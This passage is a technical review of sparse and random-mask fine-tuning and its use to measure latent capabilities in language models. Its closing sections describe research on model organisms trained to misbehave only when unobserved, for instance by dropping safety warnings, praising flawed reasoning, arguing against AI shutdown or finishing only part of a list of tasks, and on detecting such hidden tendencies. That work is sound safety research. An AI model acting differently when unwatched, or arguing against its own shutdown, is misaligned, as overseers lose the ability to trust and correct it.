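Suppose one weight is 0.5 and has a gradient of 0.02, while another is 0.01 and has a gradient of 0.005. A rule based on gradients alone picks the first weight. GEM picks the second because its score is 0.5 and the first weight's is 0.04.

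GEM also sets how many weights to train in each layer. It multiplies the overall strength of each layer's scores by their entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread over the weights. Layers with strong, widely spread scores get a larger share of the trained weights.

Kang and colleagues trained 0.1% of the weights in OPT-125M (125 million weights), OPT-1.3B (1.3 billion) and Microsoft's Phi-2 (2.7 billion). Averaged over seven language tasks, GEM beat random masks by 2.6, 2.5 and 1.3 points respectively. It also slightly beat full fine-tuning on all three models. Its lead over random masks varied widely by task. For OPT-125M, the lead was 0.2 points on SST-2 and 5.9 on MultiRC, a reading comprehension test.

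They also tried two harder tasks with Phi-2. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GEM scored 48.8 and a random mask 48.0, both well below the 53.4 of full fine-tuning. On MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, GEM scored 43.6, a random mask 40.2 and full fine-tuning 47.8.

Some sensible ways of selecting weights did worse than random selection. Masks of the weights with the largest gradients averaged 1.9, 3.6 and 0.8 points below random masks on the three models. When Kang and colleagues used GEM's scoring rule but gave every layer the same number of weights, it also did worse than their random masks, on both tasks they tried and with all three models. For OPT-125M on SST-2, accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 89.3% for the random mask. GEM's advantage therefore seems to depend heavily on how it divides the budget among layers. A useful further test would be to divide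 a random mask's budget in the same way.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Each result averages only three runs, and the paper gives both 93.8% and 94.8% accuracy for what appears to be the same experiment with OPT-1.3B on SST-2. That discrepancy is larger than GEM's reported lead over random choice in that experiment, which was 0.7 points.

Choudhary, Sulaıman and colleagues (2025), in *GaLLoP*, use almost the same score, the gradient divided by the size of the weight. They trained two open models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA3 8B, on eight sets of common-sense questions, updating between 0.24% and 2.86% of the weights. GaLLoP beat SAFT, which selects weights by gradient alone, by roughly 10 points on average.

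That is a much larger margin than GEM's, but Choudhary and colleagues did not include a random mask in their comparison. Kang and colleagues found that gradient-only masks, like SAFT's, did worse than random ones, so GaLLoP's margin over a random mask may be smaller than its margin over SAFT. GaLLoP and SAFT also used the same learning rate, 0.00002, which may have suited one better than the other.

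Choudhary and colleagues show that fine-tuning can fail if the wrong weights are trained. Training the Gemma weights with the largest pretrained values left accuracy at 3% to 4%, no better than before fine-tuning, while training those with the smallest values raised it to about 50% to 70%. Accuracy started low partly because Gemma often didn't answer in the right format, repeating the question or all of the possible answers instead of choosing one.

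The best rule for choosing weights probably depends on the model and on how it is trained. GEM and GaLLoP divide the gradient by the weight's pretrained value, which favours small weights. The rule that worked best for Stahlberg and colleagues at their smallest budget multiplies each weight's change by its pretrained value, which favours large ones. Dividing the change by the pretrained value also beat random choice in their experiments, but by less.

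### When a random mask is a fair measure

The table lists the comparisons by share of weights trained. The last column is the best selection rule's score minus the random mask's score, in points on each study's own scale. Taking the best of several rules slightly favours selection.

| Weights trained | Model and task | Study | Lead of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | Gecko, translation | Stahlberg and colleagues | 2.4 |
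| 0.01% | Gecko, translation | Stahlberg and colleagues | 0.3 |
| 0.01% | XLM-RoBERTa, finding names | Ploner and Akbik | 2.8 |
| 0.08% | RoBERTa base, four tasks | Ploner and Akbik | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | XLM-RoBERTa, finding names | Ploner and Akbik | −0.1 |
| 0.1% | OPT-125M, seven tasks | Kang and colleagues | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | OPT-1.3B, seven tasks | Kang and colleagues | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | Phi-2, seven tasks | Kang and colleagues | 1.3 |
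| 1% | XLM-RoBERTa, finding names | Ploner and Akbik | 0.1 |

Within each model tested at several budgets, selecting weights has a large lead over choosing them at random at the smallest budget. The results at 0.1% disagree, so no single percentage marks the point where selection stops helping. But a random mask is a fair measure of what a model already knows only where selection adds little. That is least likely at very small budgets, where success would be the best evidence of latent capability. Donoway and colleagues trained 10 to 100 random weights in 2025, which would be at most 0.00001% of a model with a billion weights, a tenth of the smallest share in the table.

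Random masks mostly err by underestimating what the model knows. If 100 random weights recover half of the performance gap, the best 100 would recover at least as much, so the finding that few weights are enough still holds. If 100 random weights recover nothing, the model may lack the skill, or the mask may have missed the weights that could bring it out. This error can also distort comparisons between tasks. With OPT-125M, random masks came close to the best selection on SST-2 but fell well short of it on MultiRC, so relying on them would underestimate what the model knows about MultiRC.

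Choosing weights by their gradients on the task already puts information about the task into the mask, so evaluators can't avoid the problem by always using selected masks. But they can train a selected mask of the same size, with its own learning rate, as a check. If it does much better than several random masks, the number of random weights needed for the task overestimates how many weights have to change.

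## 2024 and 2025: how a very small random subset is trained

If training a random mask recovers none of the performance gap, the model may lack the skill or the training may have failed. Training fails easily because settings that suit full fine-tuning barely change a model with only a thousand trainable weights. Researchers had mostly treated random masks as a weak baseline until Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, matched full fine-tuning with them on a range of tasks. They did this by raising the learning rate to as much as 100,000 times the rate that worked best for full fine-tuning.

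### The procedure

Studies differ in the details, but a careful experiment goes roughly like this:

1. Draw the positions. A random number generator, started from a recorded seed, picks the weights to train.
2. Freeze all the other weights at their pretrained values.
3. Run the model on a small batch of examples, measure the loss, and work backwards through the network to find the gradient at each chosen position.
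4. Change only the chosen weights, then go on to the next batch.
5. Start again from the pretrained weights with a different learning rate. Keep the rate that scores best on validation examples, which are separate from the test, and repeat this search for every budget.
6. Repeat with other seeds, and report the average and the spread.
7. Save the positions and the changes.

Xu and Zhang select each weight for training independently with probability p, so the number of trained weights varies from mask to mask. If the expected number is 100, the actual number will usually fall between 80 and 120. When training very few weights, it is therefore better to select a fixed number of them at random.

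Most of these experiments use the training algorithm Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step whether its gradients are large or small. AdamW can also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. If a programmer freezes weights only by setting their gradients to zero, weight decay may still shrink them. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.1, these weights would shrink by 1% per step, to 37% of their original size after 100 steps.

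The random seed matters most when the mask is tiny, since training ten weights in one part of the network may affect performance much more than training ten in another. Reporting the best of several masks amounts to selecting weights by their performance on the task. Testing five budgets and six learning rates with three seeds each takes 90 training runs for a single task and model.

### Xu and Zhang's results

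Xu and Zhang used three sizes of OPT, a family of open language models, and eleven tasks. Eight tasks came from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding problems. The others were SST-2 and two sets of questions about written passages, SQuAD and DROP. For each task they sampled 1,000 training examples, 500 validation examples and 1,000 test examples, and went through the training examples five times. They tried six learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.1, and averaged three runs.

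All the random positions were in the query and value matrices, which are two of the weight matrices in each attention layer. Attention layers are the part of the network that passes information between words. The percentages in the table are shares of the whole model, and the scores are averages over the eleven tasks.

| Share trained | OPT-125M: weights | Score | OPT-1.3B: weights | Score | OPT-13B: weights | Score |
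|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (full fine-tuning) | 125 million | 62.4 | 1.3 billion | 70.2 | 13 billion | 75.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.29 million | 62.0 | 1.6 million | 70.8 | 6.6 million | 75.9 |
| 10% | 12.5 million | 63.3 | 130 million | 71.7 | 1.3 billion | 76.6 |
| 1% | 1.25 million | 62.5 | 13 million | 71.3 | 130 million | 75.9 |
| 0.1% | 125,000 | 62.1 | 1.3 million | 70.9 | 13 million | 75.8 |
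| 0.01% | 12,500 | 60.6 | 130,000 | 70.3 | 1.3 million | 76.1 |
| 0.001% | 1,250 | 57.0 | 13,000 | 66.7 | 130,000 | 75.2 |

They also tested BitFit, two methods that add small trainable parts to the model or its input, and a variant of LoRA. With OPT-13B, every method averaged between 75.4 and 76.7 across the eleven tasks, including every random mask of 0.005% or more. Differences this small may be noise. On one SuperGLUE task, CB, the OPT-13B masks scored from 76.2 to 89.3 with no clear trend by mask size, and a difference that large on one task changes the overall average by 1.2 points.

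Xu and Zhang conclude that larger models cope better with sparser masks. This is true when masks are compared by the percentage of weights trained, but the pattern is different when they are compared by the number. With about 130,000 trained weights, all three models came within 0.7 points of full fine-tuning. With about 13,000, OPT-125M fell short by 1.8 points and OPT-1.3B by 3.5. Aghajanyan and colleagues had found that larger models need fewer random directions, but these results do not show that they need fewer trained weights. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the larger models, because their full fine-tuning scores are also higher.

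Some tasks barely respond to training, which is not visible in the averages. On ReCoRD, a reading task, OPT-125M scored between 50.6 and 51.5 with every method. At the smallest budget of 1,250 weights, its best learning rate was 0.000001, the lowest one tried, which can hardly have changed the weights. Training may have contributed nothing to a high score on such a task, so the score is not evidence that a few weights were enough. The budget made a large difference on SQuAD, where OPT-125M scored 62.4 with full fine-tuning, 55.7 with 12,500 random weights and 41.9 with 1,250. The paper does not report scores before training, so it is unknown how much of the gain from full fine-tuning the smaller budgets recovered.

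Small masks did worse relative to full fine-tuning when there was more training data. With 1,000 examples of MultiRC, OPT-1.3B scored 67.6 after full fine-tuning and 68.8 with 0.01% of its weights trained. With all 27,300 examples, the scores were 81.2 and 74.5. Xu and Zhang explain that a larger dataset takes more trainable weights to fit. The same mask could therefore recover all of the gain from full fine-tuning or only part of it, depending on the number of training examples.

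The main result also held for other models. Xu and Zhang trained 0.001% of Llama 2's 7 billion weights, or about 70,000, on four tasks. Its accuracy was no more than a point below that of full fine-tuning on three tasks and 2.9 points below on the fourth. Training 0.01% of an image model's weights gave 97.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.5% for full fine-tuning. On a set of satellite and aerial photographs, however, accuracy was 3.4 points lower than with full fine-tuning.

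Scattering the trained weights across the matrices seems to help. When Xu and Zhang trained whole columns instead, OPT-13B's average score with the smallest number of trained weights fell from 75.2 to 71.5.

### Why fewer weights need larger steps

For OPT-125M on SST-2, the best learning rate rose tenfold each time the share of weights trained fell tenfold, from 0.00001 at 10% to 0.1 at 0.001%. The other tasks mostly followed the same trend, but less regularly.

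Simple arithmetic accounts for most of this. Because Adam moves each chosen weight by about the learning rate η, the loss falls in one step by roughly

η × (sum of |g| over the chosen weights)

where g is a weight's gradient. With a tenth as many weights, the sum is about a tenth as large, so η has to be ten times higher for the same progress. Suppose 10,000 weights with similar gradients each move by 0.001. A mask of 100 such weights would have to move each one by 0.1 to have the same effect.

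Training with the smaller mask also moves the model further from its pretrained weights. The distance, defined as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 0.1 for the 10,000 weights and 1 for the 100. Xu and Zhang measured this distance in their trained models and found that it grew as the masks became sparser.

They also checked whether low learning rates fail because a small mask lacks capacity. On SST-2, sparse masks trained at low rates kept improving as training went on. The masks had enough capacity but needed more training steps, so an evaluator who stopped early would have underestimated the model.

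Even Xu and Zhang may not have tried high enough learning rates for their smallest subset. When they trained 0.001% of OPT-13B's parameters, the best rate on nine of the eleven tasks was 0.1, the highest they tried.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trains even fewer weights, between 10 and 100. If the SST-2 pattern for OPT-125M continued, the best learning rate for 100 weights would be about 1.25. The pattern probably doesn't extend that far, because a language model's weights are often only a few hundredths in size and the arithmetic above assumes changes small enough to leave the gradients roughly the same.

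### The theory behind the learning rates

A high learning rate normally makes training unstable because, where the loss is sharply curved, a large step overshoots the minimum and increases the loss. Xu and Zhang estimated the largest curvature of the loss in OPT models and found that it was lower when the mask was sparser, so larger steps were safe.

To explain why, they analysed linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of d features. Training minimises

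L(w) = (1/2n) ‖y − XMw‖²

Here X holds the features of the n training examples, and y holds their target values minus the pretrained model's predictions. The vector w holds the changes to the weights, and the mask M randomly keeps each change with probability p and sets it to zero otherwise. Each eigenvalue λᵢ of the matrix MXᵀXM measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction. Xu and Zhang prove that, with high probability, each λᵢ is close to p times its value without a mask.

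Gradient descent, the plain version of training, is sure to converge only if

η < 2n / λ₁

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. When p falls tenfold, λ₁ falls about tenfold, and the highest safe learning rate rises about tenfold, much as in the experiments.

The analysis also covers how far the solution ŵ lies from the start. If the noise in the target values has variance σ², the expected squared distance satisfies

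E‖ŵ‖² ≥ Σ σ²/λᵢ

with the sum running over the eigenvalues above zero. Smaller eigenvalues make the right-hand side larger. If all of them shrink in proportion to p, this minimum distance grows as 1/√p, so a tenfold smaller budget makes it about 3.2 times as long.

These results rest on strong assumptions: the model is linear, it has far more features than examples, and every feature lies between zero and a fixed maximum r. The distance result also assumes that the targets are a linear function of the features plus Gaussian noise. It includes only the noise's contribution to the distance, so the minimum it gives is zero when the targets have no noise. The experiments instead trained non-linear networks with AdamW.

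The theorem also gives little information about the smallest masks. The error it allows between each eigenvalue and its predicted value is at least 2r²√(2dn³). With 1,000 examples and 13 billion features, standing in for the weights of OPT-13B, this error exceeds the largest possible predicted value when p is below about 0.08%. The evidence that the pattern holds at 0.001% therefore comes from the experiments.

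### SpaRTA

Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, give a more practical account of training a random mask. Their method, SpaRTA, leaves the model's own weights in place and keeps two short lists, one of the chosen positions and one of the changes, which all start at zero. At each step, the program:

- adds the changes to the chosen weights;
- runs the model and calculates a gradient for each change;
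- subtracts the changes again, which restores the pretrained weights;
- updates the list of changes with Adam.

Storing each trained weight takes 48 bits, with two 16-bit integers for its row and column and a 16-bit number for the change in its value. A mask of 100 weights would fit in 600 bytes.

Full fine-tuning with Adam stores four numbers per weight: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. For a model with 7 billion weights, Rios and colleagues put this at 56 gigabytes. SpaRTA needs 14.8 gigabytes when 1% of the weights are free, and 14 of those hold the frozen model. These figures leave out the intermediate results kept for calculating gradients. Training only 100 weights instead of 1% would therefore save less than a gigabyte, so the reason to train so few is to learn about the model. SpaRTA also takes time to add and subtract the changes, and it trained faster than full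 fine-tuning only when more than about 90% of the weights were frozen.

Rios and colleagues tested the base and instruct versions of Gemma, which has about 2 billion weights, and Mistral, which has 7 billion. The developers had trained the instruct versions further to follow instructions. The table averages scores from the first version of the paper across seven GLUE tasks. LoRA and SpaRTA trained similar numbers of weights, a little under a million for Gemma and about 3.5 million for Mistral.

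| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SpaRTA | Output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, base | 84.4 | 83.2 | 74.7 | 66.2 |
| Gemma, instruct | 85.1 | 83.6 | 83.1 | 56.2 |
| Mistral, base | 88.0 | 88.1 | 87.4 | 75.3 |
| Mistral, instruct | 89.3 | 88.4 | 88.6 | 84.2 |

SpaRTA came within a point of LoRA on three of the four models. Rios and colleagues had noticed that full fine-tuning rarely produces low-rank changes, and they conclude in the final version's abstract that the number of trained weights probably matters more than the adapter's form. The result for the fourth model, the base version of Gemma, doesn't fit that conclusion, because SpaRTA trailed LoRA by 8.5 points.

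The cause may be a learning rate that was too low. For the GLUE tasks, Rios and colleagues tried rates up to 0.001 and trained for two passes through the data. When Xu and Zhang trained OPT-1.3B, the best rate was usually 0.001 if they trained 0.05% of the weights and 0.01 if they trained 0.01%. SpaRTA trained 0.037% of Gemma, which is between those two fractions, so the best rate could have been higher than any that Rios and colleagues tried.

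SpaRTA's results with base Gemma fit this explanation fairly well. It matched LoRA on SST-2, which has 66,000 training examples. It trailed LoRA by 11, 14 and 20 points on the three smallest datasets, which have between 2,000 and 8,000 examples and so allowed far fewer steps. On the smallest, RTE, it did worse than training the output layer alone. But too few steps can't explain everything, because SpaRTA also trailed by 7.5 points on MNLI, with 100,000 examples. Rios and colleagues do not report which rate each GLUE run used, so the explanation remains a guess.

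A separate problem is that SpaRTA trains more than the random subset. It also replaces the model's usual output layer with a small one for the task and trains all of it. For a task with two classes, Gemma's new layer has about 4,100 weights. The base model started at about 50% accuracy on IMDB, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy to 96.9%. Training only the output layer raised it to 93.6%, which is about 93% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

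An evaluator who trained 100 random weights together with a new output layer would mostly measure the output layer. Xu and Zhang avoided this by training only weights inside the attention layers.

### Numerical precision

Even with enough steps, a run can fail because the computer rounds the numbers it stores. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 1/64 and 1/32 (about 0.0156 and 0.0313), neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/8,192 apart, or about 0.00012. The computer rounds anything in between to the nearest one.

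bfloat16 stores a weight of 0.02 as 0.0200195, the closest value it can represent, and the next value up is 0.0201416. If Adam adds 0.00005, the result is 0.0200695, which rounds back to 0.0200195. The same thing happens at every step, so 100 updates that should have added 0.005 in total leave the weight where it started. An update of 0.0001 is large enough to round up to the next value, which moves the weight by 0.00012.

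The usual remedy is to keep a second copy of the trained weights in a 32-bit format, add the small updates to that copy, and round only when running the model. The copy takes 4 gigabytes for a billion weights but only 400 bytes for 100, so there is little reason to omit it when training so few.

SpaRTA avoids part of the problem by storing the changes separately. Bfloat16 numbers are much closer together near zero, so a change that starts at zero can build up from small updates. But SpaRTA stores the changes in bfloat16 too, and the gaps between bfloat16 numbers widen as a change grows. Once a change passes 1/64, further updates of 0.00005 are lost, just as they were for the weight of 0.02.

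Updates of 0.1 or 0.01, which suit very sparse masks, are too large to disappear in this way. But if a sparse run reuses the learning rates of full fine-tuning, typically 0.00001 or 0.000001 in Xu and Zhang's experiments, and keeps the chosen weights in bfloat16 with no higher-precision copy, many of those weights would never change. Full fine-tuning is less vulnerable because it includes large numbers of weights close to zero, which small updates can still change.

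### Telling a failed run from a missing skill

The model's score can stay the same after training either because the weights selected by the mask barely moved or because the model lacks the skill. An evaluator who tried only one learning rate might therefore report that a dangerous capability was absent when the training had failed to elicit it.

The learning rate also affects comparisons between budgets. Kane and colleagues trained random fractions of a LoRA adapter in models with hidden behaviours, using 100 training steps and three to five seeds. For one set of experiments, they list a single learning rate, 0.0002, for budgets from 0.5% of the adapter to all of it. With an Adam-type algorithm, each weight could move by only about 0.02 in 100 steps. They report that the models learned nothing when too few weights were trained, but with a higher rate, the models might have learned with fewer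 weights. This problem affects their main comparison less, because it compares each model with a control trained in the same way.

Xu and Zhang's longer runs suggest checking whether a low score still rises with longer training and higher learning rates before treating it as evidence that a skill is missing.

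## 2025: the number of trained weights as a measure of latent capability

Xu and Zhang tested random masks as a more efficient way to fine-tune a model. In 2025, Elizabeth Donoway and nine co-authors used the same kind of training to measure what a model can already do. In their paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, they looked for the fewest weights that must change for a model to reach a given score. If very few must change, the model probably had most of the skill already.

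### The design and the main results

Donoway and her co-authors treat elicitation as fine-tuning with a limit on how much information the model can take in. Because a random mask carries no information about the task, whatever the model learns from the examples has to fit into the new values of the chosen weights. A hundred 16-bit weights can hold at most 1,600 bits, the equivalent of 200 characters of plain text.

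The researchers report in the paper's abstract that training 10 to 100 random weights can recover up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model, and that training thousands to tens of thousands can recover 95%. The abstract does not include the names of the models or tasks, the number of training examples, the number of masks per budget or the settings for full fine-tuning.

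Those last settings matter because the gap is measured up to the fully fine-tuned score. In the earlier made-up example, 100 random weights raised a model's score from 40% to 60%, halfway to the 80% of full fine-tuning. If poor settings had held full fine-tuning down to 70%, the same 100 weights would appear to have recovered two-thirds of the gap. Tuning the learning rate carefully for small budgets but not for full fine-tuning would therefore make small budgets look better than they are.

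### What "up to 50%" means

"Up to 50%" means that between 10 and 100 weights recovered about half of the gap for at least one combination of model and task. The same number of weights may have recovered far less for others.

The best of many results is also partly luck. Suppose the true recovery from training 100 weights is 40% of the gap for each of 20 combinations, and each gap is 40 points wide. With 500 test questions, the standard error of the accuracy is about 2.2 points, or 5.5% of the gap. The highest of the 20 measurements would then average about 50%, rather than the true 40%. Repeating the best case with new masks and new test questions would show how much of its result was luck.

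The 95% figure may also describe favourable cases, since Xu and Zhang's results don't fully agree with it. When they trained about 13,000 random weights of OPT-1.3B, its average score over eleven tasks was 66.7, compared with 70.2 after full fine-tuning. That 3.5-point shortfall would be 5% of the gap between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned scores only if the gap were 70 points, which would put the pretrained model's score near zero. It almost certainly scored much higher, because several tasks offer only two possible answers and guessing earns points. So 13,000 weights probably recovered well under 95% of this model's average gap.

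The difference may have several causes. Xu and Zhang trained weights only in the query and value matrices, and they may not have tried high enough learning rates for their smallest masks. The OPT models may also have had less of the necessary skill before fine-tuning. It's hard to say which explanation is right without a list of the models and tasks in the 2025 experiments.

### Why the budgets are upper bounds

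The researchers describe their budgets as upper bounds on the smallest number of weights needed. If a random mask succeeds, its budget is enough, but a mask that fails may only have missed the right weights, as the comparisons with selected masks showed.

A model with a billion weights has about 10⁷⁴² different sets of 100 weights, and an experiment might test five of them. A smaller set might also have worked with a higher learning rate or longer training.

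This limits what a comparison between two tasks can show. Suppose it takes 500 randomly chosen weights to recover half of the gap on task A, and 5,000 on task B. The true minimum could still be 400 for task A and 50 for task B, if a few particular weights matter a lot for task B and random masks usually miss them.

An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by reporting 5,000 as the number of trained weights at which random masks, trained in a stated way, recover half of the gap on average, rather than as an estimate of the minimum. Others can check this result by repeating the measurement. The number depends on the training method as well as the model, so two models are comparable only if the evaluator trains both in the same way and searches equally hard for the best learning rate.

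### The logistic curve

Donoway and her co-authors found that a logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of trained weights and the share of the gap recovered. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts near 0, rises most steeply halfway up and then levels off near 1. Their budgets run from 10 to tens of thousands, so the natural horizontal scale is the logarithm of the budget, on which every tenfold increase covers the same distance. The curve is then

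R(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k (log₁₀ n − log₁₀ n₅₀)))

where R(n) is the performance gap recovered with n trained weights. The curve has two adjustable numbers. The midpoint n₅₀ is the budget that recovers half of the gap, and k sets how steeply the curve rises.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the share recovered divided by the share still missing:

ln(R / (1 − R)) = k (log₁₀ n − log₁₀ n₅₀)

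Each tenfold increase in the budget therefore adds k to the logarithm of the odds. On a graph of log-odds against log-budget, the S-curve becomes a straight line with slope k.

To illustrate the curve with hypothetical numbers, suppose a model recovers 50% of the gap with 100 trained weights and 95% with 10,000.

- At 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so n₅₀ is 100.
- At 95%, the odds are 0.95/0.05, or 19, and their natural logarithm is about 2.94.
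- Going from 100 to 10,000 is two tenfold increases, so k is 2.94/2, or about 1.47.
- At 1,000 weights, the log-odds are 1.47, which gives 1/(1 + e^(−1.47)), or about 81%.

The 50% in this example is the most the researchers report for 100 weights, so the table adds a second made-up case in which 100 weights recover only 20% of the gap and 10,000 still recover 95%. This second case has a slope of about 2.17 and a midpoint of about 440 weights.

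| Weights trained | Recovered if 100 weights give 50% | Recovered if 100 weights give 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 19% | 3% |
| 100 | 50% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 98.8% | 99.4% |

Both cases fit the published ranges, but they differ a lot when few weights are trained. An evaluator who knew only that training 10,000 weights recovered 95% could not tell them apart.

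In the first case, going from 10 to 100 weights raises the recovered share by 31 percentage points, or about a third of a point for each extra weight. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by 14 points, or about 0.0015 of a point for each extra weight. Closing the last part of the gap therefore takes many more weights per point than closing the first. One possible explanation is that the test questions differ in how many weights they require, with many needing a few hundred and some tens of thousands. Another is that full fine-tuning taught the model something new, which training only a few weights can't do.

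A good fit doesn't show which explanation is right, because many processes produce S-shaped curves. Testing the curve also requires more than two budgets, because a logistic curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any two points between 0 and 1, as long as recovery is higher at the larger budget.

A curve that levels off at 1 also can't describe a restricted run that beats full fine-tuning, as Xu and Zhang's 10% masks did on average for all three OPT models. Fitting such data requires either letting the top of the curve vary, which adds a third adjustable number, or accepting a poor fit at the largest budgets.

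### How precisely the curve can be measured

The curve could greatly reduce the training needed to find the budget that recovers 95% of the gap. An evaluator could train at a few smaller budgets, fit the line and extrapolate, although the result would be sensitive to small errors.

Suppose the gap is 40 points, and masks of 50 and 500 weights recover 30% and 70% of it. The fitted midpoint is then about 160 weights, and the predicted budget for 95% recovery is about 8,600. If the two measurements had been 35% and 65%, the midpoint would be the same, but the predicted budget would rise to about 38,000. These changes of five percentage points are within ordinary error for a test of 500 questions.

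Measuring the 95% budget directly isn't easy either. If the gap is 40 points, the missing 5% is two points of accuracy, or ten questions on a 500-question test. That is less than the standard error of a single score, so the evaluator would need several masks and a longer test to distinguish 95% from full recovery.

The midpoint is therefore probably the better number for comparing models. It lies where the curve is steepest, so an error in the measured score changes the estimated budget least. It also depends less on whether full fine-tuning taught the model a few skills it lacked.

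### Differences between tasks and models

Donoway and her co-authors report that the pattern holds across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families. This claim is about the shape of the curve, so two tasks could both follow logistic curves while one had its midpoint at 50 weights and the other at 50,000. An evaluator trying to tell elicitation from teaching needs to know how far apart the midpoints are, but the abstract includes no separate budgets for tasks, sizes or families.

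The abstract also doesn't show whether the necessary budget grows, shrinks or stays level as models get larger, because the published range of "thousands to tens of thousands" of weights is too wide. If the budget for 95% grew in proportion to the model, it could be 1,000 weights for a model with 1 billion weights and 70,000 for one with 70 billion. Both numbers are within the range, and both are 0.0001% of the model. A constant budget of 10,000 weights would also be within the range at both sizes, but its share of the model would fall from 0.001% to about 0.00001%.

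Other studies have produced conflicting results on how model size affects the number of trained weights needed. Su and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer to match full fine-tuning. In Xu and Zhang's experiments, OPT-1.3B with about 13,000 trained weights fell further below its fully fine-tuned score than OPT-125M did.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, also found that larger models needed smaller updates to reach 95% of their best performance. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers instead of showing it answers to copy. On six mathematics tests, training 16 numbers raised the average score of a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 32.7 to 37.1, while full fine-tuning raised it to 48.0. For a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3 to 50.1, while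 full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2. The performance gap recovered was therefore about 29% for the smaller model and 66% for the larger one. The counts of trained numbers aren't directly comparable with those for random masks, because each number here moves many weights together in fixed proportions, as in the random-subspace experiments.

The 2025 results also extend to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. The researchers add that the relationship holds when they increase inference compute, the amount of calculation a model does while answering. A model can use more inference compute by, for example, writing a longer solution or producing several answers and choosing the most common one.

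This check is useful because training a few weights might only make the model work longer on each question. For example, the model that scores 40% before training scores 60% with 100 trained weights and 80% after full fine-tuning. If the untrained model could reach 60% just by writing longer solutions, and the other two scores stayed the same, the 100 weights would have recovered nothing beyond what extra inference compute provides. The reported robustness is evidence against this in general, but the abstract doesn't give a figure for how much the recovered share changed with more inference compute.

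### A supervised test with 13 trained numbers

Morris and colleagues also tried training very few numbers with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked solutions. Their results are useful to compare with the 2025 budgets, although the method is different. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised its score from 76% to 83% with 13 trained numbers and to 84% with 120.

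Training a small set of numbers therefore produced a clear gain, but training nine times as many added only one more point. In the first made-up logistic case above, the same increase would have raised the recovered share of the gap from about 21% to 53%. Morris and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trained numbers. The difference from the 2025 results could come from the task or from how they chose which combinations of weights to train.

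The starting score also depends on how the model is tested. Elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues list 88.2% as the same model's score on the same test before fine-tuning, a figure taken from another group's experiments. This is higher than either supervised result, so the way a researcher poses the questions and reads the answers can matter more than training 120 numbers. If the testing method makes the starting score too low, training a few weights can recover much of the gap just by correcting how the model presents its answers.

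### A follow-up on hidden behaviours

In 2026, Kane and colleagues, including Donoway, used random subsets to find out whether a model has a tendency that it shows only in rare circumstances, rather than whether it has a skill. Their experiments also show how the budget varies with the model and with what it has to learn.

They began with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, to misbehave only when the instructions at the start of a conversation implied that nobody would review the replies. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers, another praised flawed reasoning, and a third argued against shutting down AI systems. For each copy, they also trained a control that always behaved well.

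Kane and colleagues tried ten ordinary ways of provoking the bad behaviour, such as writing the first words of the model's reply or asking it to play another character. The flawed models and the controls misbehaved at rates too similar to distinguish.

They then trained random subsets of each model's weights on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, without the instructions that normally triggered it. With 5% of the weights trained, each flawed model learned faster than its control to misbehave in general. For most behaviours the difference was largest when they trained 3% to 10% of the weights. Neither model learned anything when they trained much less, and the controls caught up when they trained all the weights.

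An evaluator won't always have a matched control, so Kane and colleagues also trained each of the five flawed models on all five sets of examples. When they trained 5% of the weights, four of the models came close to the result of full fine-tuning if the examples showed their own hidden flaw, but not if the examples showed a different one.

The exception was laziness, which meant finishing only part of a list of tasks. All five models were hard to train to do this, including the one that already had the flaw. The researchers suspect the list format was the cause, since the other behaviours involved ordinary prose. A large number of trained weights can therefore reflect the form of the task as well as the model's latent capability.

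### Results from larger models

Kane and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven model organisms that other researchers had built from Qwen3-14B. They trained on 200 examples of behaviour related but not identical to the hidden behaviour. For a model with a hidden bias against AI legislation, the examples dismissed safety checks and argued for releasing powerful AI quickly. The model organisms again learned faster than the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when the team trained 10% to 20% of a LoRA adapter. The team had picked these seven partly because their hidden behaviour showed clearly, so the method may do worse on subtler cases.

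Two further experiments used models with flaws that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma3-27b-it sometimes expresses apparent distress after several rounds of conversation. Kane and colleagues trained it to express distress, to answer English questions in modern Greek and to mention birds in almost every sentence. Training 5% of the adapter produced almost as much distress as training all of it. The Greek and bird behaviours needed at least 25%.

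Gemma can presumably write Greek without any training, so it may have needed the large budget only because it had no tendency to answer an English question in Greek. The number of trained weights may therefore be a misleading measure of capability, because a model may need a large budget to do something it can already do but normally doesn't.

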